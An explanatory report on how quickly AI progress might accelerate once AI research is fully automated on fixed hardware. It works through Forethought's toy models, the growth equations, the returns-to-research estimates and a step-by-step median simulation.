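# How long a software-only intelligence explosion would last after AI research is fully automated

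## What the question is and where the estimates come from

A software intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Most AI research is done at a computer. If AI systems could do all of it, each improvement would yield better researchers, who might find the next improvement sooner. People have argued since the 1960s about whether such a loop would speed up or slow down, mostly without numbers. The research group Forethought has made the fullest attempt to supply them. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether progress would accelerate. In its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden asked how fast and how far it would go.

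The length of the period matters because some defences take time however clever AI becomes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of disease: AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, ship them and give them to one person at a time.

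### Handing the research to machines

A researcher at an AI company thinks of a way to improve a model, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it on the company's chips, reads the results and decides what to try next. AI already does much of the coding. Fortune (2026) reported that engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, and that Claude writes more than 80% of it. Chan and colleagues cite a broader Anthropic measure, the share of research and development work that AI finishes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

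Forethought calls AI that can do all of AI research ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". Forethought's Davidson and Houlden stipulate that ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, so the total amount of thinking going into AI research rises 900-fold. They could have chosen a different definition, since a company that replaced each researcher with one slightly better AI would also have automated its research while hardly increasing its supply of research labour.

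For a company with a thousand researchers, the 900-fold stipulation implies the labour of 900,000, which falls between a high and a low estimate of the AI workforce and is proportionally closer to the high one. The high estimate comes from Chan and colleagues. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that can train such a model can afterwards run a great many copies. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million, and Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way. This assumes that an expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's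 models, which may be wrong at first. Eth and Davidson at Forethought raise the possibility that the earliest ASARA needs thousands of seconds of machine thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

### Software, chips and a year of progress

AI has improved for two broad reasons, more computing power and better software. Developers have increased computing power by spending more on chips or by buying better ones. GPT-3, for instance, was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Forethought uses "software" to mean everything except computing power: the design of the neural network, the training algorithm, the data, the fine-tuning that shapes a trained model's behaviour, and the "scaffolding" of tools and programs around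 it. ChatGPT was a software advance that is hard to quantify, since OpenAI made it by adapting GPT-3.5, an existing model, to informative dialogue and giving it a usable interface.

Researchers combine the two sources into one quantity called effective compute. Davidson defined it in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as physical computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. He suggested that one arithmetic operation used for training with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. A developer with the same chips in both years would then have ten times as much effective compute in 2025, a gain of one order of magnitude.

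According to Forethought, the effective compute behind leading AI systems has recently grown about tenfold a year. A "year of progress" means a tenfold increase from software and chips combined. By Forethought's count, the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 took about three years, and the advance from GPT-3.5 to o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, took about three more. Each advance corresponds to roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

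Davidson and Houlden attribute half of this progress to software and half to computing power. If computing power stays fixed, a year's worth of progress takes two years of software work at the old pace. Making three years' worth of progress in one calendar year therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

The even split is a convenient assumption, but newer evidence suggests that software contributes more than half. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from the AI trends research institute Epoch AI, estimates that software alone multiplies effective compute about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If that is right, and chips add the roughly threefold that Forethought's figures imply, effective compute would grow about thirtyfold a year, with software supplying two thirds of the growth in orders of magnitude. Three years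 of progress would then need four and a half years of software work, rather than the six implied by an even split. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that software would improve as quickly if the supply of chips were fixed. Some of the best-known software advances help much more at large scale, so part of the apparent gain from better software may have come from the growth in computing power over the same period. Better data probably explains another large part of the gain, and it is less clear how far that depends on scale.

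### Why the software loop could outrun the others

AI could speed up its own development through hardware as well as software, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares the delays. When AI improves software, the main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Fine-tuning takes much less time. When AI designs better chips, factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but matching the number of chips already in use would take perhaps a year, an estimate based on how quickly Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has been doubling. Expanding production further means building new chip factories, which takes years.

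Software is also likely to be the first of these fields that AI fully automates. The work is entirely digital, and AI companies can generate the training data from their own workflows. In chip-making, by contrast, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other firms, and experiments happen in the physical world.

A software-only intelligence explosion would run on existing chips, so it avoids the common objection that even a very capable AI would have to wait for new hardware. Chan and colleagues list four other things that could slow it down. Easy improvements run out, so each new one takes more research. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and either could fall short. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Some steps, especially long training runs, take time no matter how many researchers there are.

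### From I. J. Good to Forethought

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better ones, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded, in a passage that Davidson and colleagues quote, that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". His argument doesn't include a rate of improvement, so it is consistent with an explosion that takes a weekend or a century.

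Later writers disagreed widely about the speed. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", drawing on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. In 2014, Nick Bostrom was unsure but thought it plausible that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks.

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy applied economists' methods for studying research and development. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the second AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was possible. In his full model, closing the gap took about twelve years with human effort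 alone, and about five when AI took over research tasks as it became able to. The median over many runs with randomly drawn inputs was about three years.

That calculation ends at roughly the point of full automation, where this report's question begins. Davidson offered only a best guess about what follows, which was that it would take less than a year to go from AI that matches human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to AI that very significantly surpasses them. His main reason was that such AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, at a time when software was already doubling about once a year. He said this had not been his main focus.

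The two papers from 2025 cover the period after full automation. In March, Eth and Davidson at Forethought held hardware fixed and asked whether software progress would keep accelerating or slow down as improvements grew harder to find. They looked at how much extra research past improvements had required, and judged continued acceleration at least decently likely. Even if progress slowed, they expected systems already able to automate AI research to keep improving at about today's overall pace for a year or so.

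Davidson and Houlden followed in August. They kept the question about acceleration and also estimated how much faster software would improve when ASARA arrives, and how far it could improve before reaching effective limits, the point where better software can't get more capability out of the same chips. They combined the estimates in a simulation. Forethought places the result between two other views. The AI 2027 scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is faster, and Davidson and Houlden give only about a 20% chance to an explosion quicker than its median. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would get past a single order of magnitude.

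Davidson worked on the 2023 model and both 2025 papers, and he and Eth are among the many co-authors of Chan and colleagues' article. Agreement among these works should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

### The scenario Forethought assumes

Forethought's forecast assumes that one AI developer uses ASARA internally for all of its AI research, and that the computing power available for that research then stays constant. It also assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand what has changed, check that the new systems are safe or assess the legal risk, and that each doubling of effective compute continues to improve AI's abilities by as much as it has in recent years.

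These assumptions bias the forecast in different directions. Holding computing power fixed makes it too slow, because computing power would very probably keep growing. Ruling out pauses makes it too fast, because a company might well stop to test a system that had just rewritten its successor, or a government might require it to. The assumption about scaling could make the forecast too fast or too slow. Developers may have to use a lot of computing power to generate high-quality data, which they did not need to do in the past, or they may find designs that scale better than current ones.

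Davidson and Houlden's main simulation also assumes that ASARA arrives suddenly at a company that had not used AI in its research before. In reality, slightly less capable systems would already have sped up the research and used up some of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden accept that the simulation overstates the explosion for this reason, and they ran a variant with a gradual build-up to check how much it matters.

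### What a window is

The simulations forecast an amount of progress per unit of time, with no set point at which the explosion has "happened". How long people would have therefore depends on how much progress is judged to matter. In this report, "the window" means the time from the deployment of ASARA until AI has made a stated amount of further progress.

The choice makes a large difference to the measured duration, even for the same run of events. Suppose software improved at a steady ten times its old pace after ASARA. On Forethought's even split, one year of progress would take about ten weeks, three years of progress a little over seven months, and ten years of progress two years.

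Three years of progress is a natural threshold because it equals the step from GPT-3.5 to o3, but starting from AI that already matches top human experts at AI research. Six years of progress would be a millionfold gain in effective compute. Forethought illustrates this gain with a rough conversion from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A developer that began with 30,000 expert-level AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person and far more able than any human expert. Someone worried about the first AI that clearly outclasses human scientists might choose the three-year threshold, while six years might suit someone more concerned about an AI workforce that no institution could supervise.

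Davidson and Houlden's headline estimate is a roughly 60% chance that software alone compresses at least three years of progress into one year or less, and a roughly 20% chance that it compresses at least ten. As Forethought describes it, the calculation counts any twelve-month period with these amounts of progress. If progress accelerates, the fastest twelve months may begin well after ASARA is deployed. The chance of three years of progress in the first year after deployment can therefore be lower than 60%, but not higher.

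## How the model turns research effort into months

How long a software-only intelligence explosion lasts depends partly on whether each software improvement adds more to the AI research workforce than to the difficulty of finding the next improvement. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model whose numbers are small enough to work through by hand.

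### AIs that write papers

A simple example is a computer with room for one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Papers are the only form of progress, and their only effect is to reduce the computing power each AI needs, so after enough papers the same computer has room for twice as many AIs. The AIs never become smarter. They are all equally productive, and two of them write twice as many papers as one.

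Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The lone AI needs two months for the first doubling. The computer can then run two AIs, but they have to write six papers, which takes three months. After that, four AIs have to write 18 papers, which takes four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time while the work triples, so every doubling takes 50% longer than the last, a pattern Forethought calls a "fizzle".

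Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first still takes two months. Two AIs then write three papers in a month and a half, and four AIs write four and a half papers in a little over a month. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, so the endless series 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … adds up to 8. Taken literally, the model implies that software would become infinitely good eight months after automation. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to stop the improvement before then, if nothing else stops it first.

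Improvements get harder to find in both versions, but progress accelerates in one because the work needed for each doubling of software grows more slowly than the workforce. If that work exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months and software would grow at a steady exponential rate.

### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson at Forethought express the balance as a single number, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. At r = 1, each doubling of software requires as much research as all the research before it. The required work therefore doubles each time, but so does the AI workforce, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. In the toy model, r settles at about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

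A single r is only useful if the relationship holds over a long stretch of progress, and the support for that is indirect. Researchers probably find the easier ideas first, and a typical idea improves software by some percentage rather than by a fixed amount. Other technologies show a similar pattern. For decades, the costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a roughly steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. But these curves track production, and firms may have learned as much from manufacturing as from research. Economists use a related assumption to explain why growth stayed roughly constant in the 20th century while the number of researchers rose exponentially. Forethought prefers this form to the main alternatives but lists it among the assumptions more likely to be wrong in a way that overturns the analysis.

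r would equal exactly 1 only by coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might hold progress near the rate that r = 1 would produce. They would add barriers when progress seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, as governments did with restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

### The equations

The toy model has no experiments in it, and its researchers never get in one another's way. Davidson and Houlden's simulation at Forethought allows for both. It rests on three equations, adapted from a standard economic model of growth through research:

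Rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)

L = d × S

S is the level of software. R is the total research input, which combines L, the cognitive labour going into software research, with C, the computing power available for experiments. The last equation describes the feedback from software to research. AI does all the research, so the supply of labour rises in proportion to the level of software. The letters a, b, c and d are constants that set the units and the starting pace.

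The Greek letters determine how the pace changes:

- **α (alpha)** is the share of software progress attributable to labour rather than to computing power. Davidson and Houlden's central value is 0.5.
- **λ (lambda)** reflects crowding. At λ = 1, doubling the research input would double the pace. Researchers working side by side duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results, so Davidson and Houlden use 0.6.
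- **β (beta)** is how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0, a given research effort would always improve software by the same percentage. At the central value of 0.25, each doubling of software cuts that percentage by about 16%.

Since C is constant, substituting the other two equations into the first and dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate of software:

Growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β)

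Software's doubling time is inversely proportional to its growth rate. When S doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λα − β), so the doubling time is multiplied by 2^(β − λα).

Davidson and Houlden then replace the three Greek letters with two quantities that are easier to estimate. One is p = λα, the parallel-labour exponent, which gives the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. The other is r = λα/β. Since β equals p/r, the rule becomes:

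Next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

This r has the same meaning as in the toy model. If software and research labour both grow at steady rates, with computing power fixed, the gain from extra labour must exactly offset the growing difficulty, which happens when software grows λα/β times as fast as labour. Researchers can therefore estimate r by comparing the two historical growth rates, after allowing for the growth in computing power over the same years.

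### What r and p each control

The sign of the exponent depends only on r. If r is above 1, then 1/r − 1 is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last, while if r is below 1, each doubling takes more. The value of p determines how strong the acceleration or deceleration is, but can't turn one into the other.

The toy model assumes p = 1, since two AIs there write exactly twice as many papers as one. Eth and Davidson at Forethought made the same simplification in another illustration, in which software first doubles in a month. With r = 3, each later doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r never fell, software would reach infinity in under three months. With Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of p = 0.3 instead, each doubling would take 87% as long as the one before, and software would reach infinity in nearly eight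 months.

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling time as a share of the last, p = 1 | The same, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 109% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 89% | 97% |
| 3 | 63% | 87% |

When r is below 1, a low p also makes progress slow down more gradually. With r = 0.7 and p = 1, software that first doubles in a month improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With p = 0.3, it improves more than 300-fold in a year, because each doubling takes only 9% longer than the last. More crowding among researchers (a lower p) helps here because the comparison holds r fixed, and since r = p/β, a lower p implies a lower β. More crowding fits the historical record only if improvements have been getting harder to find more slowly than they would otherwise seem to. Davidson and Houlden's best evidence is about r, so they vary p and r independently in their simulation and let β adjust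 to fit.

There is hardly any direct evidence about p. Forethought uses a range from 0.15 to 0.6 and says it knows of no good evidence for the crowding term. In an earlier online comment, Davidson put λ at about 0.4 and said that Tamay Besiroglu, who has studied algorithmic progress, saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. With α at 0.5, those figures give a p of 0.2 or 0.1, and 0.1 is below the simulation's range.

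### What the equations simplify

In the formula for R, extra labour can raise the pace without limit, even though the supply of computing power never grows. In economists' terms, Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power to 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a more general formula in which the pace can have a ceiling. In one example, where labour substitutes for computing power slightly less easily, the pace starts at 1 with one unit of each input and approaches a ceiling of about 32 as the developer adds labour.

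The difference matters more as the AI workforce grows. Ignoring crowding and weighting the two inputs equally, 900 times as much labour would raise the pace 30-fold under the simulation's formula and about 10-fold under the alternative. A further millionfold increase in labour would bring the total speed-up to 30,000-fold under the simulation's formula but only about 30-fold under the alternative. Under the alternative, α in effect shrinks as labour outgrows computing power. Since r is proportional to α, an explosion that began with r above 1 could fall below it long before software approached its limits.

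The model also simplifies what it means for software to "double". Better software lets a developer run more copies of an AI and makes each copy more capable. Davidson and Houlden measure both effects in copies, so an improvement in capability counts as one doubling if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. When Forethought also published the paper on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader doubted that this could work for long. The reader argued that a few months into an explosion, the best AI might be making discoveries that no number of human-level researchers could make in the same time.

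Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter AI. He said the model only needs an exchange rate for small steps. For example, a modest gain in ability might be worth tripling the number of researchers, which speeds up progress by half. The model then assumes that every later gain of the same size speeds up progress by half again. He conceded that it would be wildly unrealistic to expect literal copies to keep helping at this rate, but most of the "copies" stand for extra ability, which might keep helping. He hoped the two unrealistic assumptions would roughly cancel out, but the model doesn't test whether they do. Davidson and Houlden base the exchange rate on toy machine-learning experiments and, with less weight, on studies of human productivity, and then extend it to AI far more capable than any person.

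The model's treatment of data is another weakness, and Davidson called it one of the biggest. Much recent progress came from training on text that people had already written, and AI researchers can't find another supply as large as the internet. Davidson thought AI might compensate by creating training material for the specific skills it lacked, since internet text is poorly suited to teaching many real-world tasks.

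### The ceiling

With r fixed above 1, the equations lead to infinite software in a finite time, as the toy model does. To prevent this, Davidson and Houlden at Forethought cap software at its effective limits and lower r as software approaches them. Each doubling of software reduces r by the same amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limits. If the limits are 100 doublings away and r starts at 2, each doubling subtracts 0.02.

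Under this rule, progress stops accelerating well before software reaches the ceiling. If r starts at 2, it falls to 1 after half the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and if it starts at 1.2, after a sixth of them. From then on software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Davidson and Houlden assume a straight-line decline for convenience, and they say it could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns could worsen much sooner, perhaps because many of the remaining improvements need experiments too large for the available computing power. They could also stay close to their starting value until software is within a factor of ten of its limits. Both possibilities are hard to check in advance because no one has yet seen the stretch of progress that the rule describes.

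### How fast software improves now

To produce an answer in months, the simulation needs a starting speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, a figure they reach in two steps. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, meaning that after that time developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. That estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, so Davidson and Houlden shorten the doubling time to six months.

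Eth and Davidson had reached six months by a slightly different route in the earlier Forethought paper, taking a value roughly midway between two estimates. One was a doubling time of about eight months for language-model training, with a 95% interval from five to fourteen months. The other was an informal estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability had halved every 3.6 months since late 2021. The second figure overstates the pace of software progress, because cheaper hardware and lower profit margins also reduced the cost.

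Davidson and Houlden then halve the six months to three, because they measure software improvements in terms of the number of copies. A developer that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model on the same chips, which they judge to be equivalent to about two doublings in the number of copies. The three-month figure therefore depends on how useful better software is for research, which no one has measured directly.

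### The median case, step by step

The simulation is four lines of code, which double the level of software, add the time taken, update the doubling time and lower r. A critic on LessWrong argued that the statistics and economic formulas around it looked far more rigorous than the evidence for its inputs justified. Davidson shared the worry about false precision and removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it would estimate. He defended writing out the model because others can then change its assumptions and see what follows.

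The model is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet with Davidson and Houlden's central inputs: an initial speed-up of 8, r = 1.2, p = 0.3, and limits 11 years of progress away. The speed-up and the limits come mostly from expert judgement, while r comes from the record of past research. The calculation below is this report's own.

The model first converts years of progress into software doublings. Software doubles every three months, or four times a year, and supplies half of all progress, so one year of overall progress equals eight software doublings. Three years of progress are therefore 24 doublings, and the 11 years to the ceiling are 88.

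The ceiling is 88 software doublings, though a footnote in the Forethought paper could seem to put it at 44. The footnote converts years into doublings at four a year, but it counts doublings of effective compute, each worth about two software doublings in the simulation's units. The published results also fit 88. At four software doublings a year, even the most distant ceiling Davidson and Houlden consider, 16 years, would stop software after 64 doublings, or eight years of overall progress. Yet 18% of their simulations produce at least ten years of progress within a single year.

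The first doubling takes about 11.4 days, which is the old three-month doubling time divided by the initial speed-up of 8. The second takes 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)), or 2^−0.05, times as long. That is 97% of the first, or about 11 days. The ceiling rule also lowers r by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, so the next doubling time shrinks by slightly less. Repeating these steps gives the following path.

| Progress since ASARA | Software doublings | r | Length of next doubling | Time elapsed |
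|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 |
| 1 year | 8 | 1.09 | 9.2 days | 2.7 months |
| 2 years | 16 | 0.98 | 8.6 days | 5.0 months |
| 3 years | 24 | 0.87 | 9.7 days | 7.3 months |
| 4 years | 32 | 0.76 | 13.8 days | 10.3 months |
| 5 years | 40 | 0.65 | 27 days | 15.1 months |
| 6 years | 48 | 0.55 | 79 days | 26.4 months |

Three years of progress take a little over seven months. The explosion is fairly mild. At its fastest, just before the five-month mark, software improves about a third faster than on the day the company deployed ASARA. At the initial pace, eight times the old one, three years of progress would have taken nine months. The feedback loop shortens this by less than two months, so most of the compression comes from the initial speed-up.

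For the same reason, some of the less certain inputs have little effect on the result. Varying p across Forethought's range changes the seven months to between about six and about eight. Replacing the three-month doubling time with six months, and halving the number of doublings in a year of progress to match, also gives about eight months. The initial speed-up has a much larger effect, because every duration in the table is inversely proportional to it. If it were 4 instead of 8, three years of progress would take almost 15 months.

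The ceiling rule matters more the more software improves. If r stayed at 1.2, three years of progress would take about six months instead of seven, but six years of progress would take about nine months instead of 26. If r fell twice as quickly, as it would with a ceiling at 44 doublings, three years of progress would take about ten months, and software would reach its limits before making six years of progress.

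## What past AI research shows about whether progress would accelerate

Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r is 1.2, only slightly above the level at which progress would accelerate after full automation. They based it mainly on the record of human research. People can try to estimate r before AI can do research alone because r relates the amount of research to the improvement in software, whoever does the research.

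### Comparing two growth rates

The basic estimate of r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers doubles every two years while the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year, software efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of researchers, so r is 2. Strictly, the calculation should use the total research done so far rather than the current number of researchers. But if the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate, so either can be used.

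Davidson and Houlden at Forethought think the best data of this kind comes from Epoch AI's study of computer vision. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It used the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, which implies that research effort doubled roughly every 13 months. The 5th to 95th percentile range was 0.8 to 2.4, so r could easily have been below 1. In the earlier Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson say the true uncertainty is wider, partly because the average researcher's quality may have changed over the decade.

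Epoch AI's central estimates for four other fields vary widely:

- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, where it measured how much data a system needs to learn by trial and error
- 3.5 for satisfiability solvers, which look for a way to make a long logical formula true
- 1.1 for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints

Eth and Davidson consider all four less relevant to leading AI systems than image recognition is. The highest estimate is more than four times the lowest, so software has no typical value that could be applied to AI research.

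Eth and Davidson also made a much broader comparison. Across many classes of algorithm, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year. American programming jobs grew about twelvefold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold, or around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. They put little weight on this figure, and most programmers don't research algorithms. For computer hardware, Davidson had earlier estimated a similarly high r of about 7 over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, counting all research spending rather than labour alone. Those figures may be too high, but they suggest that an r above 1 would not be unusual for computing.

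### From 1.4 to 1.2

The computer-vision figure measures training efficiency in a period when computing power was growing fast. The simulation needs the returns to AI labour alone, with computing power fixed, at the time ASARA arrives. Davidson and Houlden at Forethought make five adjustments to convert the first measure into the second.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
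| Starting point: computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Software also improves after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before ASARA arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

**More capable AI.** Like the simulation, this estimate counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings in the number of copies. The toy machine-learning experiments behind that factor of two suggest about 1.7, and the studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. With the other adjustments unchanged, a factor of 1.7 would give a final r of 1.02, and 2.5 would give 1.5.

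**Later improvements.** Fine-tuning, scaffolding and better prompting improve a model beyond its main training run. Individual techniques have often improved performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. It is much less clear how quickly such gains accumulate as research effort grows, and they may run out if the underlying model stays the same. The factor of 1.45 is a judgement.

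In the past, growing computing power let researchers run more experiments each year. That growth would stop in a software-only explosion, but Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter to account for this. They argue that the most useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, which have grown so much that companies can't run more of these experiments than before. Work on fine-tuning and scaffolding also needs less computing power.

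Reducing r by a quarter is less than the paper's equations might suggest. With α at 0.5, a given percentage growth in computing power contributes as much to progress as the same growth in labour. If the two had grown equally fast, half of past progress would have come from computing power, and r should fall by half. A reduction of a quarter is right only if the useful supply of experiments grew about a third as fast as labour. Cutting r by half and leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged would give a final value of about 0.8, and progress would slow down from the start.

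As hardware grew, researchers could look for algorithms that work at scales nobody had tried before. Some of those algorithms were probably easy to find, and researchers would have no new scales to explore if hardware stayed the same. To allow for this, Davidson and Houlden use OpenAI's measurements of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition. The amount needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months rather than every nine.

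This adjustment at least uses two measurements, but they cover different years and use different methods, which may explain some of the gap. The adjustment may also be too harsh. OpenAI's method tracks the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which falls every year, so it leaves out advances that only help in large training runs. A developer in a software explosion could use those advances because it would still have its large stock of chips.

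**Worsening returns.** Returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in software, so software may come to resemble the others. Davidson and Houlden apply the simulation's ceiling rule to the years before ASARA, taking today's software to be about ten orders of magnitude from its effective limits. Each order of magnitude of improvement then lowers r by 0.17 from its starting value of 1.7. They expect about three orders of magnitude by 2030, since training efficiency improves by one roughly every two years.

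This adjustment has less support than any of the others, since it combines a guess about the limits with a guess about the path towards them. It also doesn't quite match the simulation, which puts the limits 11 orders of magnitude beyond ASARA, and so about 14 beyond today's software. With those limits, r would end at about 1.35. Eth and Davidson at Forethought add that r is more likely to be above 1 if ASARA arrives soon. But that depends on how much software improves beforehand, which could be a lot even in a short time if AI is already speeding up the research.

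Davidson and Houlden also offer a check that avoids having to value smarter AI by counting only software improvements that let a developer run more copies of the same AI. More efficient training reduces running costs less than training costs, so they lower the 1.4 to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that make a trained model cheaper to run, such as removing unneeded parameters or storing numbers less precisely. They therefore think an r above 1 is fairly likely even without smarter AI. But this check leaves out the three reductions in the main chain, and applying them in the same proportions would lower r to between 0.3 and 0.6. Their case for acceleration on fixed hardware therefore depends heavily on AI becoming more capable.

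### Why Forethought gives both 60% and 50%

Davidson and Houlden at Forethought set the lower bound for r at a third of 1.2 and the upper bound at three times 1.2, a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They use a log-uniform distribution, in which r is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. The chance that r exceeds 1 is therefore the share of the range above 1 on a logarithmic scale:

ln(3.6/1) / ln(3.6/0.4) = 1.28 / 2.20 = 58%

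They round this to 60%, the chance that progress initially accelerates after the first speed-up. Their headline estimate is coincidentally also roughly 60%, but it is the chance of at least three years of progress within one year.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts the chance that the software loop alone sustains acceleration at about 50%. It cites the range of 0.4 to 3.6 and the range of 0.5 to 2 that Eth and Davidson reached after allowing for fixed hardware. Since 1 is halfway between 0.5 and 2 on a logarithmic scale, a log-uniform distribution over that range puts exactly 50% of the probability above 1. Both estimates assume that people do nothing to slow the research.

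The difference between 50% and 60% is small compared with the uncertainty about the middle of the range. Widening the range hardly changes the probability of acceleration, which would still be 56% with bounds at a fifth of 1.2 and five times 1.2. But if the middle were 0.8 instead of 1.2, as it would be with the larger reduction for experiments, the probability would be about 40%.

### Newer estimates, including one from inside the companies

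In November 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill of MIT estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues treat these estimates as the main evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields include 1, and the wider one runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

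Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors. Either way, the count depends on where a field begins and ends. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by computer-vision research, which a count of language papers would miss. But counting every computer-vision paper would include a lot of unrelated work. The count could overstate or understate the growth in research effort, depending on whether the missing research grew slower or faster than the counted research.

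The measure of output is also crude. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. The data also can't separate the benefit of adding researchers from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Their estimate of λ averages 1.4 across the three fields, which means doubling the research effort would more than double the pace. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. The ratio that gives r may still be roughly right even if its parts are wrong, but the speed of any acceleration also depends on the parts. Chan and colleagues use these values to calculate how soon progress would become ten times faster.

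Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate using OpenAI's staff and computing power after the release of ChatGPT, instead of paper counts. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency improved about threefold. They based the weight of each input on how AI companies divide their research budgets. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research. After some adjustments, Ho and Whitfill gave computing power two thirds of the weight and labour one third.

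On these figures, software efficiency grew slightly more slowly than the combined inputs, which gives an r of about 0.95 if both inputs keep growing. If computing power is fixed, only labour can grow, and it has a weight of one third in the combined inputs, so r falls to about 0.3. The same correction for fixed computing power reduces the central estimates from the paper counts to between 0.4 and 0.6.

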